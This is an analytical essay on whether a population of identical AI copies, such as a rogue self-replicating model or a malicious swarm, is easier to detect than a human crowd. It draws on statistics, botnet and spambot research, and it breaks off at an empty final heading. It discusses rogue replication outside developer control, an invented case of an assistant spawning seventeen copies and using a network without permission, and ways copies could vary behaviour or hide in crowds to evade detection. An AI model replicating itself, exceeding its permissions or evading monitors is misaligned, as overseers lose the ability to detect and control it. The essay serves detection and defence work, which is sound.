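# Whether a population of identical AI copies is easier to detect than a crowd of humans

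## What is being compared, and what counts as detection

A homogeneous population of AI systems consists of many copies of one model acting at the same time, whether or not they communicate. The copies have the same learned parameters, so they tend to share habits, errors and blind spots. An observer who combines small traces of those habits from many accounts might recognise the copies as a group, while an equal number of unrelated people would go unnoticed. The opposing view is that copies can vary their behaviour and hide among the legitimate AI agents that now fill many online channels. The agent swarms discovered on the public internet in 2026 offer a first practical test.

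The question draws on two premises from AI safety research. The first is that advanced AI systems will be much alike. Training a large model costs far more than running another copy of it, so most organisations will find it cheaper to license an existing model than to train a rival, and those that do train rivals have reason to repeat a method that already worked. The second is rogue replication, a scenario in which a model obtains computing power, uses it to start copies of itself and keeps them running outside its developer's control. Both premises are about possible futures and are not evidence about today's systems.

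"Much alike" also doesn't specify in what respect. Two companies can use the same training method and still produce models that behave differently, because each adds further training for its own purposes. In the strictest case, every member of the population has exactly the same weights, which avoids this difficulty.

### What a copy is, and why copies are both alike and different

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. A copy is one running instance of the model, with the same weights as every other instance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) ties an instance to a particular user, interaction history, memory and set of available tools, and compares it to a running program. An instance need not correspond to a particular piece of hardware, because a server can process several instances together on one chip,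 and a single conversation can move between chips in different countries.

A model by itself only turns input into output, mostly text. It needs a harness to act on a website, which is software that turns the model's outputs into clicks, keystrokes and web requests. The model and its harness together are an AI agent, which can plan and carry out tasks such as buying a train ticket.

A little notation shows where the likeness comes from. Write θ for the weights and cᵢ for everything that copy number i has in front of it: its instructions, its task, the page it is looking at, what it has done so far. The output yᵢ of that copy is then a random draw from a probability distribution that the weights and the context fix between them:

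yᵢ ~ p(y | cᵢ, θ)

All copies share θ. They often share much of cᵢ too, because their deployer tends to give them the same standing instructions and they usually run in the same harness. They have the same inclinations when they face the same situation.

Identical copies still produce different outputs, for two reasons. First, a model normally builds its text piece by piece, and the software picks each piece at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Once two copies have picked different pieces, each continues from a different text, and their outputs can become very different. Second, the copies work in different contexts. A copy that books flights and a copy that answers forum posts will rarely do the same thing. So any two outputs may look unrelated while the frequencies over thousands of outputs agree closely, provided that the situations are comparable, which is an important condition.

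Instructions can change habits that look fixed. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven browsing agents through three tasks on a test website. The instructions for one task asked for a particular method of entering text, and only Anthropic's Claude for Chrome changed its usual method in response. Because that habit depended on the instructions, it could not serve as a permanent mark of the model.

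A signature is a regularity in text, actions, timing or software that lets an observer recognise its source. The experiments suggest that it depends on both the weights and the harness. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 models browse real websites through one harness and trained a classifier to name the model from its clicks, scrolls and pauses. The best-recognised model reached an F1 score of 96% (F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found; 100% is perfect). When they trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, it did little better than guessing. Training on both brought the average F1 score back to between 74% and 81%.

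*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with the reverse experiment. It ran one model, GPT-5.4-mini, in three open-source harnesses, and its classifier told the three apart without error in a small controlled test. A thousand copies in one harness are therefore more uniform than a thousand copies spread over several, even though all the copies have identical weights.

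### Three things that go by the name of detection

"Detecting" AI agents can mean telling that a session is automated, working out which accounts or sessions come from the same source (linking), or telling that the source is unauthorised or hostile.

Automation is a property of a single session, so in principle an observer can judge each session alone. Linking is a relation between sessions, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly. A thousand accounts make 499,500 pairs. Authorisation depends on what the site's rules, the law or the owner of the AI system permit, so the same sequence of clicks can be allowed on one site and breach the terms of another.

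An online shop, for example, releases a small stock of a sought-after shoe, and its software correctly flags 200 sessions in the first minute as automated. Of these, 140 are shopping assistants, each working for a different customer who asked for a pair. The other 60 belong to a reseller who wants the whole stock. The shop knows that all 200 sessions are automated but not which ones to block. If it blocks them all, it loses 140 customers, and if it blocks none, the reseller could buy the whole stock. Linking the 60 sessions to each other would help a great deal, but it would not prove that they should be blocked, since 60 linked sessions might belong to a price-comparison service that has the shop's permission.

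Recognising the model does not link the sessions either. The 140 assistants and the reseller's 60 agents may all run on the same model, in which case an accurate model classifier returns the same name for all 200. The shop needs to know who or what directs the sessions, which could be a person, a company or, in the rogue case, a group of copies acting together with no human directing them.

Published studies mostly address the first problem, or the related problem of identifying the agent or model. Wang and colleagues separate browsing agents from people "regardless of intent". Lugoloobi and colleagues assume that the visitor is already known to be an agent and ask only which model drives it; they did not mix their agents with human visitors. Strong results of this sort are relevant to linking, because sessions with different signatures are less likely to have one source, but they provide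 very little information about hostility.

A small test by Wang and colleagues shows how much the first and third meanings can differ in practice. They turned on the AI-blocking controls in the free service of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, and sent all seven agents to their test site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished their tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's own directory of verified bots, so the researchers think Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. If they are right, the filter stopped the agent that was open about what it was, which is nearly the opposite of detecting a hostile one.

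Calling a population "detectable" is incomplete without specifying who is observing it, because different observers see different activity. A website's operator sees the requests that reach the site and what visitors do on its pages. A network operator may see only the timing and volume of encrypted traffic, but across many sites. The company running the model can see instructions and outputs that no website receives.

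### Why behaviour has to carry the evidence

Many systems for keeping track of people online rely on things that a person has few of and keeps for a long time. A face, an identity document, a phone number and a home address are useful to a bank because a customer cannot easily produce a thousand of each. Because they also last, a bank that shuts out a fraudster has some chance of recognising the same person later.

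*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the observation that AI systems lack bodies and can copy, split, merge and vanish. In its invented example, a householder lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection, and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and calls on AI agents from other companies. Three months later, federal agents come to the door because something in the group used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that apparently approved the connection. The householder's face and address are of limited help in finding out which AI agent did what.

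Arbel and colleagues split the legal problem into "thin" and "thick" identification. Thin identification ties an AI's action to a human who can answer for it, much as banking rules require a bank to know its customer. Thick identification distinguishes the AI agents from one another. Document checks can provide thin identification when a human principal exists and is willing to come forward. Chan and colleagues propose tools for this called identity binding, in which a service verifies a legal identity and then attaches it to an agent or its actions. But many services know their users only by a pseudonym, and one party can set up many false identities. A rogue population would have no principal to bind, so a check would at best lead to a person whose details the copies had used.

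User accounts do not fill the gap, because *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that they separate only the activities of different users. Fifty copies using one user's account look like a single customer, and one person who secretly owns fifty accounts looks like fifty customers.

The closest AI equivalent of a face is probably the hash of a model's weights, a short code that is computed from all the weights and changes if any of them does. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes it as a partial identifier because two agents from the same release have the same hash, so it identifies the group but not the individual agent. Identifying the group would be enough to detect a population, but an ordinary website never sees the weights. The site would have to rely on the agent or its host to report the hash truthfully, and an agent trying to avoid detection has no reason to do so.

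That leaves what a visitor's software reveals about itself and what the visitor does. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, describes the software traces of AI agents as often homogeneous compared with those of human users, which would make agents easier to detect. Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that software traces help less than this implies. They compared their seven agents with 56 students. A classifier that used only attributes of the browser and computer, such as screen size and installed fonts, reached an F1 of about 0.82. Three of the agents produced identical attributes when they ran on the same Mac. The attributes depended more on the machine than on the agent, so agents on the same kind of machine can share them.

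F1 rose above 0.99 when the classifier used typing, scrolling and mouse movement instead. This is the best support for using behaviour, but the conditions were favourable. None of the agents was trying to hide, and the classifier had already seen each agent perform each task. When it was tested on a task left out of its training, the score for behaviour alone dropped, in the worst case to 0.63. Adding the browser attributes brought the score back above 0.93 for every held-out task. Behaviour therefore provides most of the evidence, but some of that evidence is specific to the task.

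### A thousand copies and two human crowds

One side of the comparison is a thousand copies of one model pursuing one aim through a thousand accounts. There are two reasonable choices for the human side, and they can easily give different answers.

One comparison group is a thousand unrelated people, such as the ordinary visitors to a forum on a given afternoon. They share no aim, and no habits beyond those of their language and culture. Each of them can still be recognised individually. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Crichton and colleagues of more than 150,000 people over two years, in which browsing habits were distinctive and stable enough that a person lost 78 to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new session. But recognising a returning individual is different from finding a group. These people's signatures are all distinct, so an observer has nothing to link them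 by, and there is no hidden source behind them to find.

The other candidate is a thousand organised people, such as paid commenters working for one client or volunteers who have agreed to push the same petition. They share an aim and perhaps a script and a schedule, but each has a separate body and history.

The choice matters because copies with one aim are more alike than unrelated people and are also working together. If the copies stood out from unrelated people, the whole effect might come from the shared aim, which would expose any conspiracy, human or not. Comparing the copies with organised people holds the aim constant and isolates the effect of having the same weights (and usually the same harness) in place of a thousand different minds. This is the fairer test of the claim that homogeneity itself gives copies away, and it is harder to pass.

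A test for automated sessions can expose AI copies but not people who do their own clicking. On a site that allows no agents, a reliable test of this kind would immediately expose any copy, whether there was one or a thousand, and their similarity to each other would play no part. On a site that allows legitimate agents, the same test only narrows the field to agents, and the observer still has to link the sessions that belong together. Linking is therefore the sense of detection in which copies and people can be compared on equal terms.

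Comparing the two on equal terms also means comparing them at equal levels of activity. In the experiments by Lugoloobi and colleagues, the average F1 score for identifying the model was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after fifty and 0.72 after a hundred. A more active population is easier to recognise, whether it consists of copies or humans, and copies can be active around the clock. False alarm rates must also be equal, because a rule that flags every visitor would catch every copy. A population is therefore easier to detect if an observer at the same vantage point can link its accounts with the same confidence from less activity, without wrongly linking more of other people's accounts.

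## The case that copies stand out as a group

An observer who can't tell any single copy from a person could still recognise a thousand copies as a group. A doctor learns almost nothing from one mild stomach upset, but a health office that hears of three hundred in one town on one evening will check the water. Similarly, weak signs of AI add up when every copy shows them, a signature learned from one copy applies to all the others, and the copies can't deliberately hide a habit they don't know they have.

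### Weak signs that add up

Suppose that an observer measures one feature of each account, such as the length of its posts, on a scale where people have mean 0 and variance 1. For copy number i, let the feature be

Xᵢ = √ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · Eᵢ

Z is the same for every copy and stands for whatever the weights or the common instructions push in the same direction in all of them. Eᵢ is specific to copy i. Z and the Eᵢ are all independent of each other, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two copies.

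The variance of one copy's feature is ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1. A sum of independent normal terms is normal, so a single copy's feature has the same distribution as an independent person's. No test that judges accounts one at a time can do better than chance on this feature.

The total over n copies behaves differently. It contains n√ρ · Z, with variance n²ρ, and the sum of the private terms, with variance n(1 − ρ). Together these give

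Var(X₁ + … + Xₙ) = n²ρ + n(1 − ρ) = n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The total for n independent people has variance n. If any two copies have correlation ρ, the variance of their total is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large, because shared quirks add up while individual ones largely cancel. A correlation of 0.05 is far too weak to notice in any pair of accounts, but it makes the variance 5.95 times as large for 100 copies and 50.95 times as large for 1,000.

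An observer can test for this by flagging any group whose total is unusually far from zero. If the threshold wrongly flags 5% of groups of independent people, the test catches about 42% of groups of 100 copies and 78% of groups of 1,000. It misses many groups because Z is sometimes close to zero. With ten features instead of one, each with its own independent shared term, a test that adds the squares of the ten totals catches about 98% of groups of 100 copies at the same false alarm rate.

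The value 0.05 is only an illustration, and how similar today's models are has to be measured. The calculation shows that a group can be detectable even when no single member is.

### A small deviation in every copy

The shared term Z could push the copies in either direction, and the observer didn't know which. A simpler case is a fixed deviation from human behaviour that every copy repeats. Statisticians measure its size by the total variation distance, d. For any yes-or-no question about a sample of behaviour, such as whether a post contains a semicolon, copies and people may differ in how often the answer is yes. The distance d is the largest such difference over all possible questions. It is 0 when the two distributions of behaviour are identical and 1 when some question always tells copies from people.

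When d is small, a single sample gives very little evidence of whether a copy or a person wrote it. If the two are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − d), so at d = 0.1 even the best detector is wrong 45% of the time. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detecting AI text, stresses that a better classifier can't lower this limit, because the sample doesn't contain the information needed.

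Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, put a related limit on a common measure of detectors, the AUROC. This is the chance that a detector gives a random AI sample a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They proved that

AUROC ≤ ½ + d − d²/2

which is 0.595 for d = 0.1. They expect detection to become harder as language models come closer to human writing.

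Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an observer often has many samples. Their example is a Twitter account that could be run by a human or an AI, whose posts anyone can collect. The best test computes how probable the whole collection is under each source and picks the source that gives the higher probability.

A short derivation shows how fast the errors of this test fall. Write m(s) for the probability that a copy produces sample s and h(s) for the probability that a person does. Let b be the sum of √(m(s)h(s)) over all possible samples, which measures how much the two distributions overlap and equals 1 if they are identical. For n independent samples the overlap is bⁿ. The false alarm rate and the miss rate of the best test together never exceed the overlap. Finally, b is at most √(1 − d²), which is at most exp(−d²/2).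 Hence

false alarm rate + miss rate ≤ exp(−n d²/2)

For d = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the right-hand side is exp(−5), so the two error rates add up to less than 0.7%. For n = 100 it is 0.61, so the bound only limits their sum to 61%.

| Deviation d | Upper limit on AUROC from one sample | Samples that guarantee a combined error below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 231 |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 922 |
| 0.05 | 0.549 | 3,685 |
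| 0.01 | 0.510 | 92,104 |

Halving the deviation quadruples the number of samples needed, and Chakraborty and colleagues find the same dependence on 1/d². The result is therefore much less useful to an observer when d is very small. However, the guarantee covers the worst case, and some deviations can be detected with far fewer samples. If one copy in ten uses a phrase that no person uses, d is again 0.1, but the chance that 100 copies all avoid the phrase is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

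Sadasivan's limit and Chakraborty's reply are compatible because the limit applies to a single sample and the reply applies to many. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) makes this clear by presenting them together.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and encyclopaedia paragraphs, which they mixed with continuations by language models. A simple word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 73% with one text and 97% with two texts from the same source. If the classifier's scores followed bell curves, pooling two texts would normally raise 73% to only about 81%, so the paired set-up probably helped in some other way too. Existing detectors, used without retraining, improved from around 50% to 90% as they received more text. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, and the direction of the result matters more here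 than its size.

Their n samples come from one account, but in a homogeneous population they can come from n accounts, because every copy draws from the same distribution m. Sampling across accounts may even be the cleaner test, because one post from each of a thousand people is a fairer sample of human writing than a thousand posts by one person, whose quirks could easily exceed a deviation of 0.1. A small deviation shared by a thousand copies shows up more clearly against that broader sample.

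The formula holds only if the samples are independent, and copies that react to the same event partly repeat each other. At a correlation of 0.05, the average over 1,000 copies measures a fixed deviation about as precisely as 20 independent samples would (1,000 divided by 50.95). Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and also find that the observer needs more of them. The correlation is itself evidence, as the shared-term calculation shows, but an observer who ignored it and used the simple formula would be far too confident.

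The formula also assumes that someone has already linked the samples. It compares two possibilities, that all n samples come from copies or that all n come from people. In practice, the copies are mixed in with many other accounts, and a large crowd dilutes their signal.

### One captured copy exposes the others

Looking for a known pattern is much easier than discovering one in the group. An investigator who obtains a single copy, with its weights, harness and instructions, can run it as often as necessary and record its habits in detail. Because every other copy has the same weights, the rest should show the same habits when they work in similar conditions.

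Learning the habit from one copy helps most when the habit is in an unexpected place. Suppose an observer records 1,000 features of each account and the copies share a habit in only one, again with ρ = 0.05 and a shared term of typical size, Z = 1. Each copy's value on that feature is shifted by √0.05, or about 0.22 standard deviations. An observer who doesn't know where to look has to test all 1,000 features. Testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about fifty false alarms, so each test needs a much stricter threshold. If the overall false alarm rate is kept at 5%, this observer finds a group of 100 copies about 3% of the time. An observer who has learned the habit from one copy tests only that feature and finds the same group about 73% of the time.

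A captured AI copy may reveal how the other copies write, because they are identical. Police who arrest one member of a fraud ring may learn names and plans from that person, as they might from a captured copy, but the person's typing rhythm and turns of phrase reveal nothing about how the other members type and write.

If a website has kept its logs, its operator can also use a signature found in a captured copy to search past activity, which the copies can no longer change. The population could escape a known signature by retraining, but if all the copies switch to the same new weights, they will share a new signature.

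Zychlinski points out that a website operator who knows the fingerprint of one popular commercial agent can already recognise its other instances when they visit. He also describes LLMmap, a technique that sends chosen questions to an application and identifies the exact model behind it from the answers. Both methods need only access to a product that anyone can use, not a captured copy.

The argument is weaker when copies run in different harnesses. Signatures carry over poorly between harnesses, so a copy captured in one may reveal little about copies in another. The argument is also weaker if a rogue population runs a popular public model, because a captured copy's signature would also match the model's legitimate users, and the investigator would still have to separate them from the rogue copies.

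### Habits that the copies don't know about

A group can deliberately hide a habit only if someone knows the habit exists. Suppose a model is slightly more likely than a person to compliment someone before disagreeing with them. A copy assigned to check the others' posts for anything suspicious would let the compliments through, because it would have written them too. A thousand human conspirators would have a better chance of noticing such a habit, since a phrase that seems natural to one of them may sound odd to another.

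The observer doesn't need to know the habit in advance either. The test on the group total works whatever Z means, provided the observer measures a feature that Z affects. Measuring typing speed, for example, won't reveal a habit that shows only in compliments. *Who Wrote This?* notes that a score cruder than the exact likelihood ratio can lose part of the separation between two sources, and every practical detector uses a cruder score.

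This seems the weakest of the three arguments, because a population that doesn't notice a habit from the inside may still be able to find it. With access to a large sample of human writing, the population could compare its own output with the sample, much as the observer does. Published research on detection would also describe some of its habits. Once a habit is identified, it may be easy to change, as with Claude for Chrome's method of entering text. A population can also vary its behaviour without knowing what it needs to conceal, and some of that variation might hide an unknown habit by luck.

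An observer needs to find only one measurable feature on which the copies agree too closely. To stay hidden, the copies have to vary as a human crowd would on every such feature, including those nobody has yet thought of measuring. This imbalance favours the observer, but it doesn't prove that hiding must fail.

### Botnets

Security researchers tried group detection on botnets long before AI agents existed. A botnet is a collection of computers that an attacker has infected with the same malicious program and controls remotely. The individual infected computers, called bots, can be hard to spot because they use ordinary internet protocols and send little traffic.

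*BotSniffer* (Gu, Zhang and Lee, 2008) looks for similarities between bots. It watches traffic at the edge of a network, groups computers that connect to the same outside server, and checks in successive time windows whether the members of each group respond together. One check tests whether more than half of them do something suspicious in the same window, such as sending spam or scanning for vulnerable machines. Another compares their messages pair by pair, counting the two-character pieces each pair has in common, and classifies the group as homogeneous if more than half of the pairs are similar.

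The system updates a running score after each window. A dense or homogeneous crowd adds ln(θ₁/θ₀), where θ₁ is the probability of seeing such a crowd if the group is a botnet and θ₀ is the probability if it isn't. Any other crowd adds ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), which is negative. The system raises an alarm when the score passes an upper limit and clears the group when it falls below a lower one. This simple form of pooled detection gets faster as the number of bots grows. The researchers calculate that detecting two bots that answer alike 70% of the time would take about six rounds. With four bots and a slightly lower human baseline, the expected number falls below two.

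In tests, the system detected the botnet in all eight recordings. On about 189 days of ordinary chat traffic from the researchers' university, it raised 11 false alarms among 6,848 servers. All 11 came from an auxiliary test for networks with only one suspect computer, not from the group analysis.

One of the eight recordings is especially relevant to copies that vary their behaviour, because its bots waited a random time before each contact with their server. A test for regular timing in a single computer missed them, but the group analysis detected them because several still acted within the same window. In the shared-term model, the randomness changed each bot's private term but not the common task.

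*BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) dropped the requirement that the bots contact one server. It groups computers twice, once by the pattern of their communications (such as the number of packets per connection) and once by their suspicious activities. It then looks for computers that are grouped together both times, discarding any activity group with only one member. The researchers added the recorded traffic of eight botnets, one at a time, to a day of real campus traffic. BotMiner detected all eight, identifying every bot in six of them, 258 of 259 in another and three of four in the last. Over ten days of campus traffic with no botnet added, it wrongly flagged between 0% and about 1% of the computers per day, often because they had downloaded programs from unfamiliar websites.

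These results are not fully independent, because four of BotMiner's eight recordings came from the BotSniffer study. The researchers had produced several of them in their own laboratory with four or five machines. The recordings of three of the larger botnets did not contain the attacks themselves, and the researchers partly assumed that the activity sorting would have worked.

The bots also ran fixed programs that answered the same command in nearly the same words, so their correlation was far above 0.05. A language model's outputs vary much more, which should make its copies harder to match. The bots were also detected while obeying a shared command, so the experiments can't separate the effect of identical software from the effect of a shared task. In *BotMiner*, Gu and colleagues exclude the difficult case by definition, because they count bots that receive entirely separate commands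 as unrelated infections.

### Accounts that pass one at a time

The evidence from social media is closer to the case of AI copies, because the accounts had to look human to other people. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) studied three groups of automated Twitter accounts: 991 that promoted a candidate in the 2014 election for mayor of Rome, 3,457 that advertised a phone app, and 464 that promoted products on Amazon. The accounts promoting the candidate had detailed profiles with stolen photographs and thousands of followers, and they posted a few harmless quotations a day. But whenever the candidate posted something, they all retweeted it within minutes.

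Judged one at a time, the accounts were hard to detect. Between 95.2% and 99.6% of each group were still active when the researchers checked whether Twitter had removed them, compared with 96.5% of a sample of genuine accounts. The researchers also recruited Twitter users through a crowdsourcing service to classify 4,428 accounts as spambots or genuine. At least three people judged each account, the majority decided, and test questions screened out careless workers. The workers could not reliably recognise these spambots. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a later review, reports that they succeeded with older, cruder bots but failed with the new kind.

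Comparing accounts with one another worked where judging them individually had failed. The researchers had identified the spambots by checking every suspected account against all the others for common behaviour. In *Social Fingerprinting* (2017), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues then automated the comparison. They wrote each account's history as a string of letters, one per action, and searched for the longest stretch shared by a given number of accounts.

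The longest stretch of behaviour that a set of accounts shares gets shorter as more accounts are added, because more histories have to match. *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (2016) reports that in both spambot groups studied, the length dropped suddenly only when the number of accounts approached the size of the whole group. Nearly all the spambots in each group therefore had a stretch of behaviour in common. A method based on this pattern could separate spambots from genuine accounts without learning from labelled examples.

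This success is partly circular. The researchers found the spambots by their similarity, so spambots that did not resemble each other had little chance of entering the data. Two annotators checked the labels. They agreed closely on the political accounts, but their agreement on the Amazon accounts was only fair (0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *Social Fingerprinting* also mentions earlier work on malicious groups whose members did not behave alike. The experiments support the claim that a group can stand out when its members do not, but they can't show how often groups avoid standing out.

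### People are correlated too

Comparing copies with independent people overstates how easy the copies are to detect, because real people are not independent. Millions of them post in the same minute during a football final. They pick up the same jokes and phrases, and most people in one time zone sleep at the same hours. One of BotSniffer's false alarms arose when several people in a chat channel typed long rows of the @ sign at about the same time. Even among the accounts that passed on the Italian candidate's posts, the researchers could confirm only half as spambots.

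The shared-term model can include this. Let people have a correlation of their own, ρₕ, and write ρ꜀ for that of the copies. The ratio of the two variances becomes

[1 + (n − 1)ρ꜀] / [1 + (n − 1)ρₕ]

With ρ꜀ = 0.05 and ρₕ = 0.01, the ratio is 2.99 for 100 accounts and 4.64 for 1,000, compared with 5.95 and 50.95 when ρₕ = 0. As accounts are added, the ratio levels off below ρ꜀/ρₕ, or 5 in this example. At that limit, a test on one feature that wrongly flags 5% of human groups can't catch more than about 38% of groups of copies. If people are as correlated as the copies, the ratio is 1 and the test is useless. The test therefore depends on how much more alike copies are than humans, and beyond several hundred accounts, adding more copies barely improves it.

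Observers can restore part of the advantage. They can use more features, since correlations among humans and among copies are unlikely to have the same pattern across all of them. They can also measure what everyone else is doing at the same moment and subtract it. If all visitors to a forum become more active during a football final, only the activity beyond that common rise is suspicious. BotSniffer makes a cruder allowance of this kind in its running score, which assumes that two unconnected people will send similar messages 15% of the time.

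Repetition also makes copies easier to detect. Cresci and colleagues describe a study of retweets based on the idea that accounts repeatedly reacting together probably have a common source, though a single collective burst proves nothing. Human crowds form around an event and break up, and the next event attracts a somewhat different crowd. The candidate's accounts in Rome, by contrast, reacted together to every post.

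Organised people share an aim and a schedule, which can also bring the same accounts together repeatedly. An observer can't remove that correlation by subtracting the behaviour of the general public, so the fairer comparison should use the correlation among organised people as ρₕ, which is probably higher than among the general public.

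## The case that copies can hide

The methods that expose copies as a group work only if the copies agree with each other more than people do and an observer can separate them from everyone else. People who think copies can hide doubt both conditions. Copies might vary their behaviour until there is little agreement left to measure. Or they might hide among lawful copies of the same model without changing their behaviour, in which case an observer could recognise the model immediately and still not know which copies to stop. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong.

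### Varying what observers measure

Researchers who study online manipulation make the argument from variation most explicitly. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue common objectives with varied tone and content, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. They don't all have to run on one model, but a swarm that does could fit the description.

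According to the paper, methods for finding coordinated accounts usually look for activity too similar to be independent. The accounts in Rome that retweeted a candidate within minutes failed this kind of test. Agents that use the right slang for each community and post at different rhythms could pass it.

In the shared-term model, variation lowers the correlation ρ. The test on the group total catches about 78% of groups of 1,000 copies when ρ = 0.05, but about 11% when ρ = 0.0005, where chance alone would give 5%. To hide this well, the copies would need to cut their correlation a hundredfold, which means making the shared push √ρ ten times smaller, on every feature that the observer measures. That would be hard, but a language model is better equipped for it than a human conspirator. A paid commenter with ten accounts will probably write all ten in much the same style, while one model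 can write as a teenager, a retired engineer and a worried parent, and keep notes on each.

Computer viruses provide a precedent. Early antivirus programs searched files for fragments of code that researchers had found in earlier viruses. From around 1990, virus writers responded with polymorphic malware, which changes the form of its code each time it spreads but keeps the same function. Lists of known fragments were little use against such code, so defenders began to watch what a suspicious program did when it ran, such as which files it altered.

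Watching behaviour also has problems. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes the two main ways of monitoring computers for break-ins. Signature detection looks for behaviour already identified as undesirable, so it has difficulty detecting new attacks and needs frequent updates. Anomaly detection flags anything unusual for a particular user or computer. It can detect new attacks, but an attacker may be able to train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

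The history of malware gives some support to each side. Variation defeated the detection method in use at the time, but defenders then found something harder to vary, because a virus still has to do its job. For AI copies, the equivalent would be the task. A thousand accounts that promote one candidate can change every word they write, but they still have to promote the candidate. Zohaib Ahmed, who runs the detection company Resemble AI, makes a similar point in Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*. He considers disguised agents nearly impossible to catch with tools that rely on fingerprints, but thinks that many sessions moving towards the same goal could reveal a swarm. His company sells detection, so he has a commercial interest in both claims.

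There are two reasons to think that AI copies would hide better than polymorphic malware. First, a virus usually carries out fixed steps, whereas an AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so two copies may reach the same goal by different routes. Second, and more important for the comparison with people, real volunteers in a campaign also share a goal, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements. An observer who can rely only on the shared goal would flag the volunteers along with the copies, so identical weights would no longer make the copies easier to detect than people.

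Even so, the paper recommends that platforms monitor continuously for statistically unusual coordination. It describes the result as an arms race in which defenders try to make manipulation more expensive and more likely to be discovered. The paper bases its claims about evasion on what the technology can do and doesn't test them against a working detector.

Evidence from real campaigns is also thin. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Such swarms might not exist yet, or they might have gone unnoticed. The researchers expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and judgement while AI supplies volume and translation. Some of the variety in a mixed operation would come from real differences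 between people, so it would be a poor test of whether identical copies can produce that variety alone.

### A small group in a large crowd

Copies can also become harder to find without changing anything, simply because most of the visitors to a busy site are someone else. Suppose that a site has N visitors, of whom m are copies with correlation ρ, and that all the others behave independently. The copies contribute m[1 + (m − 1)ρ] to the variance of the total and the others contribute N − m. If everyone were independent, the variance would be N, so the ratio is

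1 + m(m − 1)ρ / N

For 1,000 copies among a million visitors, with ρ = 0.05, the ratio is about 1.05, compared with 50.95 for the same copies without the crowd. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time would detect the copies about 5.6% of the time, which makes it practically useless.

A better test on that one feature wouldn't help much. In *Detection of correlations*, Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi (2011) proved a lower limit on the errors of any test for this problem when the observer doesn't know which members of the crowd are correlated. With the numbers above, their limit implies that the false alarm rate and the miss rate must add up to at least 0.7, compared with 1 for guessing.

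The formula squares the number of copies, so dilution protects small populations much better than large ones. Ten thousand copies among a million visitors have a ratio of about 6, the same as 100 copies with no crowd. A population that keeps growing on one site will eventually lose this protection.

However, the observer doesn't have to add up the whole crowd. If all 1,000 copies join a discussion with 10,000 participants, examining that discussion alone also gives a ratio of about 6. Arrival times can also help. If the copies arrive in an unbroken run, the observer needs to check only about a million possible runs of 1,000 visitors. Checking them all on one feature, with a threshold that keeps the overall false alarm rate below 5%, would find the copies about 45% of the time. Dilution therefore works best for copies that spread out in time and place, which a shared task may not allow.

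An observer who measures many features can still detect copies that spread out. *Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample* (Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2012) compares several ways of finding a small correlated group in this situation. One adds up each feature over the whole crowd. Another looks for the most similar pair of visitors. The most powerful for small groups examines every possible group of the right size. The table gives rough estimates of how many features each method would need to find the copies among a million visitors with 5% false alarms and 5% misses. The estimates are for the case where ρ is 0.05 on every feature and each feature has its own independent shared term.

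| Method | Features needed for 1,000 copies | Features needed for 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the whole crowd | 9,100 | 88 million |
| Compare every pair | 3,600 | 6,800 |
| Examine every possible group | 400 | 750 |

So there may be enough information to find even 100 copies, although they can't be detected from the total. Extracting that information is harder, because no computer could check every possible group. In a crowd of a million, the number of possible groups of 1,000 has more than 3,400 digits. Arias-Castro and colleagues suspect that for some group sizes no fast method can do nearly as well as checking them all, but they haven't proved it.

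For larger groups, the observer can use a shortcut called principal component analysis, which looks for the single pattern that explains the most variation among the visitors. It is quick to compute and begins to work at roughly N/(ρm)² features. That is 40,000 features for 100 copies but 400 for 1,000, so the observer loses very little by using the shortcut on the larger group.

Copies would be harder to detect in real data than under the table's assumptions. Features overlap, since a visitor who types quickly will also finish forms quickly, so 400 measurements of a session may contain far fewer independent ones. Ordinary visitors are also correlated with each other, so the methods could pick out football fans or a school class instead of the copies. The reply to dilution is sound in principle, but it requires much richer data than a test on copies that someone has already gathered.

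### Lawful copies and the base rate

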